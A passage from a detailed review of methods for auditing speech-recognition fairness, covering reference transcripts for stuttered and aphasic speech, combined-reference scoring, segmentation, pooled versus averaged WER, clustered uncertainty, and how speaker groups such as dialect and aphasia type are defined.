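Larger surveys of people who stutter had similar results. Toyin and colleagues surveyed 40 adults who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists, the clinicians who assess and treat speech disorders. The adults who stutter generally found transcripts more useful without the stuttering, while most of the clinicians rated verbatim transcripts highly. The team doesn't report how large the speakers' preference was, and it recruited through clinicians' networks. For *STEAMROLLER* (2026), a system that repairs stuttered speech, researchers interviewed 16 people who stutter. Two thirds said that stuttering made them harder for listeners to understand, and the researchers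 concluded from this that the speakers needed automatic repair. One third wanted to see the original next to the repaired version.

Other people who stutter object to removing disfluencies. Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, wrote rules for transcribing stuttered speech together with people who stutter, and call the usual practice of omitting disfluencies "default erasure". Their rules cover details that fluent transcribers tend to miss, such as changes in breathing. The two positions are partly compatible, because Tang and colleagues are concerned with the data used to train recognisers. A person could want a recogniser trained on faithful transcripts of stuttering and still want disfluencies left out of their emails.

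The same study shows a practical drawback of verbatim references. In a widely used collection of stuttered podcasts, agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect, was only 0.11 on whether a clip contained a prolonged sound and 0.25 on whether it contained a block, where speech stops altogether. Those annotators were not clinicians, but Tang and colleagues found that even clinicians and people who stutter often perceived the same speech differently. A reference therefore depends more on the individual transcriber when the convention requires more detail.

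Mei and colleagues note, however, that a doctor diagnosing aphasia or a therapist tracking recovery may want every repetition transcribed, because repetitions are part of what they assess. Current software may not capture this detail reliably. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites a test of four recognisers on aphasic speech in which the best had a median WER of about 21% and all four under-represented verbs. Researchers have built models that transcribe speech and detect disfluencies together, but nobody has yet validated them for aphasia.

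All this favours choosing the reference to suit the use being audited. Toyin and colleagues recommend this, having tested 11 models on stuttered speech and found that the best model depended on the reference. An evaluator would use references without disfluencies, plus a measure of meaning, for dictation, and verbatim references for clinical assessment. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) similarly says that for language learners, who also hesitate often, leaving out disfluencies may be acceptable when only the message matters, but not when someone needs the exact words. Many services now have a setting for whether to leave out disfluencies, though it works imperfectly.

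Choosing a reference transcript by its use does not settle who decides when people disagree. Mei and colleagues hold that the style the speakers prefer should be the ground truth. That seems right for captions, dictation and messages, where the transcript represents the speaker. It is less convincing for a clinical assessment, where a patient might prefer a transcript that hides the signs the therapist is looking for. A general-purpose service also has several uses. A recording of a medical appointment may become both a readable note for the patient and evidence for the clinician, so an audit of the transcription software needs a reference transcript for each use.

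### Scoring against several transcripts at once

An auditor with two references can report two WERs, or can combine the references so that the score depends less on transcription style. McNamara and colleagues combined the verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts of their podcasts, borrowing the idea from machine translation, where a sentence has many correct translations.

A program first aligns the two human transcripts word by word. It stores a single sequence of words where they agree and both versions, as alternative branches, where they differ. In the resulting network, every route from beginning to end is an acceptable transcript. A second program then finds the route that best fits the system's output and counts the output's errors against it.

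For example, the verbatim transcript of the hesitant witness's sentence, "Um, I th- I think he, he was sort of go- going to the store", adds "um, I th-", "he" and "sort of go-" to the non-verbatim one. An output may include or omit the extra words at each of these three places without penalty, so a fully verbatim output and a fully non-verbatim one both have a WER of 0.

McNamara and colleagues' other score counts only the words both transcribers agreed on, which in this example would be the eight words of the non-verbatim version.

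To see whether ordinary cleaning could achieve the same thing, they scored OpenAI's service on the podcasts after each of several steps, applied to both the references and the output:

| Scoring method | WER |
|---|---|
| Verbatim references, no cleaning | 11.21% |
| Fillers removed | 10.39% |
| Whisper normaliser also applied | 10.31% |
| Stutters and repetitions also removed | 9.56% |
| Filler phrases such as "you know" also removed | 9.23% |
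| Both references combined | 5.45% |
| Only words on which the transcribers agreed | 4.43% |

Rule-based cleaning lowered the WER by about 2 points, while combining the references lowered it by almost 6. The rules missed, for example, long repetitions and overlapping speech, which verbatim transcribers write out in full and recognisers usually skip. McNamara and colleagues conclude that published WERs greatly overstate the number of errors that affect content.

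Part of the drop is guaranteed, though, because the network contains both original transcripts. The best route through it should never have a higher WER than the better of the two, and each further reference can only lower the score. One model did score worse on the network than on either transcript, because it hallucinated heavily in one file and the alignment program takes shortcuts that can miss the best route. Some of the extra routes are also wrong. If one transcriber typed "shop" and the other misheard it as "ship", the network accepts both, and a system that made the same mistake is not penalized. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that their method can hide human errors, and suggest that a vote among three or more references could correct them.

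Combining references also changed a ranking. On ten hours of company earnings calls, Rev AI had the lowest WER on both verbatim and non-verbatim references, using a different mode for each. With the references combined, OpenAI's service had the lowest WER, at 4.50%, compared with 5.29% for Rev AI's better mode. McNamara and colleagues infer that Rev AI was better at matching its own transcribers' style and OpenAI was better at capturing the content. They work for Rev, so they had no incentive to find this result.

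The network also allows transcripts that no person wrote. Two transcripts that differ in three places give 2³ = 8 routes, and two that differ in ten places give 1,024, but in each case people typed only two of the routes. Many of the mixtures are harmless, such as one that keeps the witness's "um" and drops "sort of", but others are nonsense. When McNamara and colleagues let the program choose separately at every differing word, one acceptable route read "i'm guessing this is i'm imagine you had to guess". They therefore grouped neighbouring differences into blocks, which gave higher WERs but fewer absurd routes.

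Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, ran a competition on recordings of people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Each utterance had two reference transcripts, one with disfluencies and one without. They scored the output against each complete transcript, rather than a mixture of the two, and used the lower WER. With Whisper large-v2, the transcript without disfluencies gave the lower WER for 11.86% of utterances and the one with them for 3.48%. Both gave the same WER for the rest. This method works for short utterances, but in a long recording a system may keep some disfluencies and drop others, so neither complete transcript would fit.

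Under both methods, systems are no longer scored against the same number of words. Correctly transcribed disfluencies again add words to a verbatim system's denominator, so the same mistake raises its WER less than a non-verbatim system's. Counting only the agreed words removes this advantage. The effect was small in McNamara and colleagues' podcasts. NVIDIA's Parakeet-CTC, which tends towards verbatim output, matched a route of 184,918 words, 1.2% longer than the 182,711-word route matched by OpenAI's service. On the agreed words alone, the difference was 0.3%.

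It could matter more in a comparison of groups. About 7% to 8% of the words on the podcast routes lay outside the agreed text. In the earlier example, speakers with aphasia say 20 disfluent words for every 100 others, and control speakers say 5. If the two references differ only in these disfluent words, agreed-word scoring leaves out 17% of the verbatim transcript for speakers with aphasia and 5% for control speakers. More disfluent speech also creates more branches, so scoring accepts more possible outputs without a penalty. The gap between the groups would probably shrink, partly because false errors disappear and partly because scoring becomes more lenient for speakers with aphasia.

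Nobody has measured how much each contributes. McNamara and colleagues compared systems, not groups of speakers, and Zheng and colleagues studied only speakers with a disability. Neither method shows whether a system's output is in the style its users want. A person who prefers cleaned text would still have to delete every "um" from a verbatim transcript with a combined WER of 0.

Cost is another obstacle, since a second set of human transcripts roughly doubles it. Choi and colleagues suggest saving money by using rules to derive the other versions from one careful verbatim transcript. In the podcast results, however, the rules left in material that a human editor would have cut. After all the cleaning steps, words missing from OpenAI's output still amounted to 4.4% of the verbatim references, compared with 2.7% of the non-verbatim references that people had written. For aphasia, at least,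 the missing group comparison would need no new transcription, because Choi and colleagues already have three human references for every recording, from speakers with and without the disorder.

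## Cutting up the speech and averaging the errors

Auditors must decide where to cut a long recording into snippets and how to combine the snippets' errors into one figure for each group. Both choices can change the measured gap between groups, even when the reference transcripts are perfect.

### Two ways of cutting

Koenecke and colleagues looked for the longest uninterrupted stretches of the interviewee's speech that began and ended at natural pauses, such as the end of a sentence. Mei and colleagues used whole turns and split only those longer than four minutes.

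| | Koenecke and colleagues | Mei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Snippet | Full phrases, interviewee alone | Whole turn between questions |
| Length | 5 to 50 seconds | 2 seconds to 4 minutes |
| Fewest words allowed | 5 | 4 |
| Snippets with unintelligible words | Kept, without the transcriber's note | Dropped |
| Combining the errors | Each snippet counts equally | All words pooled |

Several of these numbers were set by the services' technical limits. Some services in the 2020 audit could not transcribe files longer than 50 seconds. In the later audit, OpenAI's service accepted files of at most 25 megabytes and Rev AI's required at least two seconds of audio, so the files sent to all six services had to meet both limits.

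Uninterrupted phrases are easy to score, but they exclude the interruptions and overlapping speech that software has to transcribe in real conversations. If one group's interviews contain more of these, the audit leaves out more of that group's difficult speech. Whole turns keep a speaker's pauses and restarts, but their length can differ greatly between groups. In Mei and colleagues' audit, the average snippet had 27 words for speakers with aphasia and 100 for control speakers, not counting fillers.

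### Errors at the edges

Auditors rely on an archive's timestamps to locate the start and end of each utterance. Mei and colleagues found that some timestamps in AphasiaBank were too imprecise for short utterances. When a cut removed part of a word or phrase from the audio, the reference still included it, so it counted as an error however well the system transcribed the clip. The researchers joined utterances into whole turns partly to reduce the number of cuts.

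Cutting that is equally inaccurate for two groups can still raise WER more for the group with shorter snippets. If cutting adds an average of e false errors to each snippet, and a group's snippets average n words, the group's pooled WER rises by e/n. One lost word per snippet would add 1/27, or 3.7 points, for the speakers with aphasia and 1/100, or 1 point, for the control speakers, widening the gap by 2.7 points. If only one snippet in ten lost a word, the gap would widen by about 0.3 points.

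An interviewer's voice left in the audio inflates WER more. If a system correctly transcribes an eight-word question that is not in the reference, the question counts as eight insertions, which add 30 points to the WER of a 27-word snippet and 8 points to that of a 100-word snippet. To find such snippets, Mei and colleagues used two services that separate speakers, looked for outputs much longer than the reference, and searched for typical interviewer phrases such as "tell me". They then checked by hand 3,425 files where these signs disagreed.

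Cutting also removes context that a recogniser could have used. Flynn and Ragni (2026) point out in *Beyond the Utterance* that predictions are typically worse near the start and end of a segment, where the model has speech on only one side. They trained models on stretches of between 10 seconds and an hour. Longer context reduced the WER by up to 14.2% of its value at 10 seconds, and the models benefited from up to about 22 minutes of it. The benefit was greatest on recordings that differed most from the training data. On similar recordings, context beyond 20 to 82 seconds brought no meaningful gain.

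If the same holds for speakers, short snippets would reduce accuracy most for groups whose speech is rare in the training data, and an audit that used snippets would overstate the gap between groups on full recordings. This is a guess, because Flynn and Ragni compared collections of recordings rather than groups of speakers.

### The same audio cut five ways

The best controlled test of segmentation comes from Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*. They recorded 129 hours of role-played customer calls by 156 speakers with 14 English accents, cut the same audio in five ways and ran 12 openly available models on each version. They always scored the whole conversation, so only the audio given to the model changed. These are some of the WERs, averaged over the accents:

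| Model | Cut by hand (average 4.9 s) | Cut by a speech detector (16.5 s) | Fixed 30 s | Fixed 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 7.9% | 8.3% | 7.8% | 7.4% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 9.2% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 18.8% |
| Canary-1B v2 | 10.6% | 11.2% | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.7% | 15.0% | 42.9% | – |

Segmentation hardly affected Qwen3-ASR, but it quadrupled Whisper's WER. Phi-4 did better than Canary on the hand-cut audio but worse on 30-second pieces. Silence may partly explain the increase in Whisper's WER. Each speaker had a separate audio channel, so a fixed 30-second piece could contain long silences while the other person talked.

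Beck and colleagues give WERs by accent only for the audio cut by the speech detector. Averaged over the 12 models, the WER was 10.1% for African American English and 7.1% for general American English, a gap of 3 percentage points. No published test seems to have changed the segmentation alone and measured the gap between groups, so it is unknown whether another way of cutting would widen or narrow it. The recordings and scoring rules are public, so someone could run that test without collecting new speech.

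### Speech that the audit leaves out

Excluding snippets changes the measured gap between speaker groups if the excluded speech is harder to recognise and one group has more of it.

The two audits treated unintelligible words in opposite ways. Mei and colleagues dropped every snippet that contained one, which probably led them to underestimate the gap. This method discards more speech when the snippets are longer. If a share p of words is unintelligible and these words occur at random, a snippet of n words is kept with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2%, 82% of ten-word snippets are kept but only 13% of 100-word snippets. Unintelligible words tend to cluster, so the real loss is smaller, but a single one can still remove four minutes of usable speech.

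Koenecke and colleagues kept these snippets and deleted only the transcriber's note, which could overstate the gap. Their results hardly changed when they dropped the snippets instead. Dropping them removes the false insertions caused by deleting the notes, but also some difficult speech. Both removals should narrow the gap, so neither effect can have been large in that audit.

Minimum lengths can also exclude the people a system serves worst. The five-word minimum removed only 29 of Koenecke and colleagues' 8,846 snippets, since few people say so little in five seconds or more. The four-word minimum probably mattered more in the aphasia audit, because some participants could say only a few words at a time. People with anomic aphasia, a mild type, averaged 14.8 usable snippets each, while people with global aphasia, the most severe type, averaged 8.1. Some of this difference may be due to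 fewer turns or shorter interviews. People with global aphasia also had a higher average WER (30.5%, compared with 11.7% for anomic aphasia), so having less of their speech, whatever the reason, lowers the WER for the aphasia group as a whole.

Auditors must also decide what to do when a service returns no transcript. Google returned none for 113 files, AssemblyAI for 75 and Amazon for 9, and these failures were more common with aphasic speech. Mei and colleagues reran the files and assigned a WER of 100% to any that failed again. If all of Google's failures were aphasia snippets in the final sample, excluding them would have lowered the aphasia group's averaged WER from 21% to about 19%. Counting them seems right, because a user would have received nothing.

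### Pauses and invented text

How an auditor cuts the speech also determines how much silence each snippet contains. Whole turns include a speaker's long pauses. Mei and colleagues found that, on average, 30.4% of each file contained no voice for speakers with aphasia, compared with 18.2% for control speakers.

Silence matters because some recognisers output words when no one is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which Whisper large-v3 returned text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. Almost all of the 56 Whisper hallucinations confirmed in the aphasia audit were in aphasia files. Thirty-five of the 56 were in a language other than English, and 16 contained captions or website text unrelated to the recording.

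Pauses may explain only a small part of that imbalance. The groups differ by 12 percentage points in silence, and in Mei and colleagues' statistical model, a file with that much more silence has about 1.3 times the odds of a hallucination. Aphasia multiplies the odds by about 4.5 when the amount of silence and other measured characteristics are equal. Neither estimate is precise, because 56 cases are few for a model with 13 predictors.

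The team also edited 241 snippets in seven ways and ran them through Whisper again in February 2024. Adding constant white noise, adding loud everyday noise and cutting the recording off mid-sentence each significantly increased hallucinations, but adding ten seconds of silence at the start did not. When a recording was cut off mid-sentence, Whisper often added a word or two that might have come next. A badly placed cut can therefore cause insertions as well as deletions.

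None of the edits produced a significant difference between speakers with aphasia and controls. This is weak evidence that pauses are harmless, because the sample was small and silence before the first word differs from a pause mid-sentence.

Ginjala and colleagues came closer to imitating a pause by inserting silence at a random point in recordings of people reading aloud. When the silence was 25% of the recording's length, Whisper-small's WER for African-accented speakers rose to 4.2 times its original value, while its WER for Canadian speakers barely changed. The ratio of the highest accent-group WER to the lowest rose from 3.2 to 15, then fell almost back to 3.2 with more silence. A few transcripts with very many errors could have caused these swings, because an accent group could have as few as 50 recordings.

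Silence can even change which group has the higher error rate. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence equal to 75% of each recording's length, Whisper large-v3's WER rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for speakers with accents from England but fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for speakers with Indian accents. They suggest that the silence interrupted the process that produced invented text for the Indian-accented recordings.

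Other current systems handle silence much better. The overall WERs of Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen, which both use a large language model to write the transcript, hardly rose in the same test. *NIM4-ASR* (2026), a comparison by the developers of a competing system, reports hallucinations in 0.01% to 1.8% of samples, depending on the type of speech, for four recent recognisers of this kind.

Systems other than Whisper also invent text. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check the output of seven models on recordings of company earnings calls. Four were versions of Whisper and three came from NVIDIA. Each model hallucinated in 21% to 44% of the snippets, and "thank you" and "okay" were among the most common hallucinations. These rates are far higher than in normal use because the team chose snippets on which the models disagreed most.

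Newer systems can also fail in ways that older audits did not look for. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes four recognisers based on large language models that sometimes translated speech instead of transcribing it, followed spoken instructions, repeated text or left out large parts of a recording. An auditor who checks only for invented sentences would miss several of these failures.

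### Pooled and averaged WER

After scoring the snippets, the auditor has to turn them into one figure for each group. Let Eᵢ be the number of errors in snippet i, Nᵢ the number of reference words, and k the number of snippets:

- Pooled WER = (E₁ + … + Eₖ) / (N₁ + … + Nₖ)
- Averaged WER = (E₁/N₁ + … + Eₖ/Nₖ) / k

Suppose one snippet has 3 errors in 5 words and another has 5 errors in 95 words. The pooled WER is 8/100, or 8%. The snippets' WERs are 60% and 5.3%, so the averaged WER is about 33%. If the auditor had kept the 100 words as one snippet, both methods would give 8%. Moving the cuts changes averaged WER but not pooled WER, even when every error stays the same.

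The averaged figure is higher whenever shorter snippets have higher WERs, which they usually do. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) compared utterances of different lengths in three collections. The WER was 41% to 73% for utterances of ten words or fewer, and 25% to 39% for those with more than about 30. Short utterances give a recogniser less context, but the pattern is also partly due to arithmetic. *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) found the same tendency and notes that the WER of a snippet with few words can easily exceed 100%. If a system wrongly adds "thank you" to a two-word answer, that snippet's WER rises by 100 points, while the same error after a 100-word turn adds only 2 points.

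A group that speaks in shorter turns therefore tends to look worse under averaging. Mei and colleagues give both figures for all six services (the gaps here come from their rounded WERs, so each could be off by a point):

| Service | Pooled WER, aphasia / control | Gap | Averaged WER, aphasia / control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rev AI | 12% / 6% | 6 points | 19% / 10% | 9 points |
| Google | 13% / 7% | 6 points | 21% / 11% | 10 points |
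| OpenAI | 14% / 6% | 8 points | 23% / 10% | 13 points |
| Amazon | 16% / 8% | 8 points | 24% / 12% | 12 points |
| Microsoft | 17% / 9% | 8 points | 26% / 15% | 11 points |
| AssemblyAI | 17% / 8% | 9 points | 24% / 13% | 11 points |

Averaging raised the WERs by 7 to 9 points for speakers with aphasia but only 4 to 6 for control speakers. The gap between the groups is larger under averaging for every service, and its mean grows from 7.5 points to 11, although Mei and colleagues describe it as consistent under the two methods. The service with the largest gap changes from AssemblyAI when the words are pooled to OpenAI when the snippets' WERs are averaged. The ratio of the two groups' WERs is close to 2 under both methods.

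The better method depends on what the audit is meant to represent. Pooled WER suits long transcripts, because it is the share of words someone would have to correct. Averaged WER suits short requests to a voice assistant, where a two-word command matters as much as a long one. If an auditor has cut long interviews into pieces for convenience, the pieces don't correspond to anything a user does, and pooling is easier to defend.

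Neither method gives each person equal weight. Suppose one speaker says 900 words with a WER of 10% and another says 100 words with a WER of 40%. The pooled WER is 13%, but the average of the two people's WERs is 25%. In an audit of aphasic speech, pooling gives the most weight to people who can speak at length, and they are often the least affected. To measure how well a system serves the typical member of a group, an auditor can calculate each speaker's WER over all of their words and then average across speakers.

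### Many snippets, few speakers

A large number of snippets can make an audit look more precise than it is. Snippets from one person share a voice, a dialect and often a microphone, so a system that transcribes one of them badly will probably transcribe the others badly too. After many snippets from one speaker, another adds much less information than a snippet from someone new.

A standard formula gives the size of the effect. If each speaker supplies m snippets, and the scores of two snippets from the same speaker have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the group's average is larger than it would be for independent snippets by a factor of

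1 + (m − 1)ρ

Koenecke and colleagues had 2,141 snippets from 42 white speakers, about 51 each. If ρ is 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 50 × 0.2 = 11, and the standard error, its square root, grows by a factor of about 3.3. The 2,141 snippets carry as much information as about 195 independent ones.

Mei and colleagues' data suggest that a correlation of 0.2 is a reasonable assumption. They split the variation in WER that their other variables did not explain into 0.01 between participants, 0.02 between snippets and 0.03 left over. Two snippets from one participant share only the first part, so their correlation is 0.01/0.06, or about 0.17. The published figures have only two decimal places, so the true correlation could be well above or below 0.17.

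Koenecke and colleagues report standard errors of 0.4 points for Black speakers' average WER and 0.3 points for white speakers'. Judging by the spread of the scores, these figures appear to treat the snippets as independent. If scores for snippets from the same speaker had a correlation of 0.2, both standard errors would be about 1 point, and the 95% margin of error on the 16-point gap would grow from about 1 point to 2.8. That gap would still be clearly distinguishable from zero, but a 2-point gap, which is more typical of some newer systems, would not be in a similar sample.

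More snippets from the same people would add little precision. Under the same assumptions, even an unlimited number from the 42 white speakers would lower their group's standard error only from about 1.00 to 0.96 points. An auditor with money for more transcription should therefore spend it on new speakers.

One way to account for the dependence is to use clustered standard errors, which leave the estimated gap unchanged but calculate its uncertainty from the variation between speakers instead of between snippets. Mei and colleagues used them in a regression that estimated the effect of aphasia at 6.6 points, with a standard error of 0.3. That standard error looks too small, because the variation between participants in their data, with groups of 321 and 216, implies one of around 0.9 points. The calculation may therefore not have grouped the snippets by speaker as intended.

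Resampling by speaker, also called the blockwise bootstrap, is easier to follow. For Koenecke and colleagues' data, a program would draw 73 Black speakers at random from the 73 in the sample, allowing repeats, and 42 white speakers in the same way. It would calculate the gap using all the snippets of each chosen speaker, then repeat the whole process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) describes the method for comparing two systems, and it also works for a gap between groups. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) describes a way to estimate the blocks from the data when the auditor does not know which utterances belong together.

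A mixed model estimates the group difference and the differences between speakers together. The version in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021) is a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts. In its usual form, for a snippet of N words, it is

log(expected errors) = log(N) + a + b × group + u

Here "group" is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and u is an adjustment for each speaker, drawn from a distribution centred on zero. The ratio between the groups' WERs is e to the power of b. The same paper shows why the adjustment matters. On two test sets of people reading audiobooks, the usual method found a significant difference between men and women in each set, but in opposite directions. One would expect this if the differences came from the particular readers in each set and not from gender.

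The choice of method can also change an audit's conclusions. When Mei and colleagues used a mixed model as a check, the effect of aphasia was 9 points (standard error 1), so the main finding held. But the estimated difference between African American and white participants fell from 4.9 points (standard error 0.6) to 1 point (standard error 2), so only the first analysis supports a claim of a racial difference. The sample had only 38 African American participants, and the mixed model gives less weight to those with many snippets.

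## Deciding which speakers form a group

An auditor can calculate a gap only after deciding who belongs to each group. An archive's labels, such as "African American" or "non-fluent aphasia", are easy to use, but they may not be the ones most closely tied to a system's errors. Auditors group speakers in five main ways:

| Grouping | Question it answers | Whom it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, such as race or gender | Do members of a social group get worse transcripts? | Members whose speech is unlike the group's average |
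| Language variety, such as AAE | Do speakers of a variety get worse transcripts? | People who use the variety only some of the time |
| Measured speech features | Which ways of speaking go with more errors? | People with many errors for a reason nobody measured |
| Clinical type | Which patients get the worst transcripts? | People with no diagnosis or a rare one |
| Clusters of similar voices | Is there a badly served group that no label picks out? | People whose voices sound typical but whose grammar does not |

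Researchers often switch from one kind of grouping to another, such as from race to dialect. Koenecke and colleagues compared Black and white speakers, but Mojarad and Tang describe the result as a doubled error rate for speakers of African American English, which the Black interviewees spoke to varying degrees. Labels can also be too broad. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) give the example of a dataset whose "Asian" dialect group includes speakers from both South and East Asia.

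Even age groups can be hard to define consistently. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) notes that CORAAL has an age label of 0–29 as well as labels of 0–19 and 20–29, because its parts use different age bands. A difference between these groups may therefore reflect where the speakers are from rather than their age.

### The case of Rochester

Koenecke and colleagues also broke down their results by interview site. Dialect density measures how many features of African American English a person's speech contains.

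| Site | Speakers | Median WER | Average dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville (Black speakers) | 21 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC (Black speakers) | 39 | 0.31 | 0.088 |
| Rochester (Black speakers) | 13 | 0.20 | 0.047 |
| Sacramento (white speakers) | 17 | 0.18 | – |
| Humboldt County (white speakers) | 25 | 0.15 | – |

The gap between the medians would have been 2 to 5 points if all the Black speakers had come from Rochester, and 20 to 23 points if they had all come from Princeville. The published gap of 16 points therefore depends on how many people CORAAL's interviewers recorded in each place, and is not an estimate for Black Americans in general.

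Herron and colleagues conclude from the Rochester data that race alone does not explain the gap. That seems right, but 13 people is a small sample, and Koenecke and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the pattern reflects the places or just these speakers. The recordings also differ between sites, since Princeville's were made on cassette.

Race is still the right grouping for some purposes, despite the Rochester result. A company that wants to know whether its Black customers get worse transcripts than its white ones has to group them by race, and a low error rate in one city doesn't help a customer in another. But the racial gap doesn't explain why the errors occur. To find out, an auditor has to look at the speech itself.

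### Counting dialect features

Dialect density is the number of dialect features in a stretch of speech divided by its number of words. Koenecke and colleagues give an example from Princeville: "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." A linguist counted five features of AAE:

- no final consonant in "at"
- a "d"-like sound at the start of "that"
- a vowel in place of the "r" in "Enterprise"
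- "done" to mark a completed action
- no plural "s" on "name"

The sentence has 13 words, so its density is 5/13, or 0.38.

The hand-coded sample of 150 snippets, 50 from each of the three sites with Black speakers, had an average dialect density of 0.11. The sites ranked in the same order by density as by WER, and snippets with higher density tended to have higher WERs. This makes dialect a plausible explanation for Rochester's low error rate, although it doesn't rule out others.

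To test the coding, two more linguists each coded ten of the snippets. Their scores correlated with the first linguist's at 0.92 and 0.74, which Koenecke and colleagues call high agreement. With only ten snippets, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Correlation also doesn't show whether the linguists heard similar numbers of features, because it would be 1 even if one linguist heard exactly twice as many as another in every snippet.

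Short snippets also make the measure noisy. One more feature in the Princeville sentence would raise its density by 0.08, which is about the average density for Washington.

The density measure gives every feature equal weight. The average snippet had 3.5 pronunciation features and 0.5 grammatical features, so density mostly reflects pronunciation. If a grammatical feature causes more errors than a pronunciation feature, two speakers with the same density could have very different WERs.

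### Two features with different effects

Mojarad and Tang's study of November 2026 tested this with reduced consonant clusters ("tes'") and an omitted "is" or "are". Their 10,036 utterances came from 223 speakers in all eight parts of CORAAL. They split them into three sets so that they could measure each feature alone and then both together:

| Set | Utterances | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters only | 4,891 | Reduced or full cluster |
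| Verb only | 2,706 | "Is" or "are" omitted or spoken |
| Both | 2,439 | All four combinations |

In all five models, the word error rate (WER) was 10 to 14 points higher when the speaker omitted a verb. Reduced consonant clusters mainly affected the transcription of the word that contained them. The odds that a model transcribed that word exactly were 1.2 to 2.2 times as high when the speaker pronounced the full cluster, but the WER of the whole utterance changed by at most 3.2 points. When each utterance was counted only once, the effect on WER was significant for only one model, wav2vec2-large.

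In utterances that could contain both features, the effects appeared to add up rather than make each other worse. The estimates are imprecise, though, and are consistent with a combined effect up to eight points smaller or four points larger than the sum. Mojarad and Tang ran 30 tests for such an interaction and found one significant result. One or two would be expected by chance, so they rightly treat it only as a lead.

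Measurement error may partly explain the weak effect of clusters. A program decided from the sound whether each cluster was reduced, and it agreed with one human coder on 64% of words and with another on 41%. The two coders agreed with each other on only 60%. Random mislabelling makes two categories look more alike than they are, so reduced clusters may cause more errors than the study found. The result for omitted verbs is more dependable because people checked them by hand.

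Race is a rough proxy for either feature. White speakers also reduce consonant clusters, including working-class speakers in the American South. Omitted verbs are more specific to AAE, but Mojarad and Tang cite older research that found them more common among speakers of lower social class. A racial category therefore combines Black speakers who often omit the verb with others who rarely do. The study could not measure how much of the racial gap the two features explain, because it used only Black speakers' utterances in which at least one of the features could occur.

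### Types of aphasia

The gap in the aphasia audit also depends on who is in the group. Mei and colleagues found an average pooled WER of 0.13 for speakers with fluent aphasia and 0.21 for those with non-fluent aphasia, compared with 0.07 for control speakers. The gap is 6 percentage points for fluent aphasia and 14 for non-fluent aphasia, so the same software would have a larger overall gap on an archive with a larger share of non-fluent speakers.

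The clinicians who recorded the interviews also diagnosed more specific types:

| Type | Fluent? | Snippets | Average WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomic | Yes | 1,454 | 11.7% |
| Conduction | Yes | 655 | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's | Yes | 230 | 17.8% |
| Broca's | No | 1,058 | 21.5% |
| Global | No | 97 | 30.5% |

These five types cover 3,494 of the 4,342 aphasia snippets. The other fifth count towards the overall gap but do not appear in the breakdown.

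A service's ranking can depend on the type of aphasia. OpenAI's Whisper ranked third of the six services for mild anomic aphasia and last for severe global aphasia. A clinic that chose software by its average performance across all speakers with aphasia could therefore choose badly for its most severely affected patients.

The last-place ranking is uncertain because the global group has only 97 snippets, so a few hallucinated transcripts could decide it. The evidence is more convincing for the wider pattern, in which Whisper did better than most of the other services for control speakers and the two mildest types of aphasia, but worse for speakers with more severe aphasia.

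### Groups found by a program

Auditors can also look for badly served speakers without using any existing label. Dheram and colleagues at Amazon tried this in 2022 as an alternative to their ZIP codes, which treat everyone in an area alike and require census data. Their method had four steps:

1. A neural network converted the start of each request, where the person says the device's wake word, into a list of numbers called a speaker embedding. Similar voices get similar numbers.
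2. The team combined the embeddings from each speaker's requests.
3. An algorithm called K-means sorted the speakers into 50 clusters. It assigns each speaker to the nearest of 50 centres, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats these steps until the clusters settle.
4. The team ranked the clusters by the recogniser's average confidence, its own estimate of the probability that its output was correct. The lowest tenth became the "bottom cohort".

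The bottom cohort made up 10% of the data and had a WER 65% higher than everyone else's. The selected ZIP codes made up 0.8%, and their WER was 41.7% higher. Clustering thus found a larger group with a larger disparity, although the two results come from different datasets.

Both disparities are large partly because the team chose the clusters and the census category for their low confidence. The ranking can also miss people whose voices a recogniser gets wrong with high confidence, because their cluster will not reach the bottom tenth. A wake word contains no grammar, so the method is unlikely to pick out people who say "She happy" unless their voices also sound alike.

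Later work suggests that such clusters partly capture accent. *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through unsupervised clustering* (2023) trained a recogniser with cluster labels, and accuracy improved for every demographic group. The largest gains were for native speakers of non-American English, native speakers from the southern United States, and people who spoke Spanish at home or identified as Hispanic or Latinx.

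Auditors also have to choose the number of clusters. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), which applies the idea to software that detects emotions, tries five values from 2 to 32. Clusters also have no names, so someone has to listen to the recordings, or compare the clusters with known labels, before an auditor can say who is badly served.

### Race, gender and other combinations

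A gap measured by one characteristic, such as race, can hide differences within each group. In Koenecke and colleagues' audit, the average WER was 0.41 for Black men, 0.30 for Black women, 0.21 for white men and 0.17 for white women. The racial gap was 20 points among men and 13 among women. Dialect may explain some of the difference, since dialect density was higher for Black men (0.13) than for Black women (0.096). Mei and colleagues likewise found higher WERs for men than for women, with the widest gap among speakers with non-fluent aphasia.

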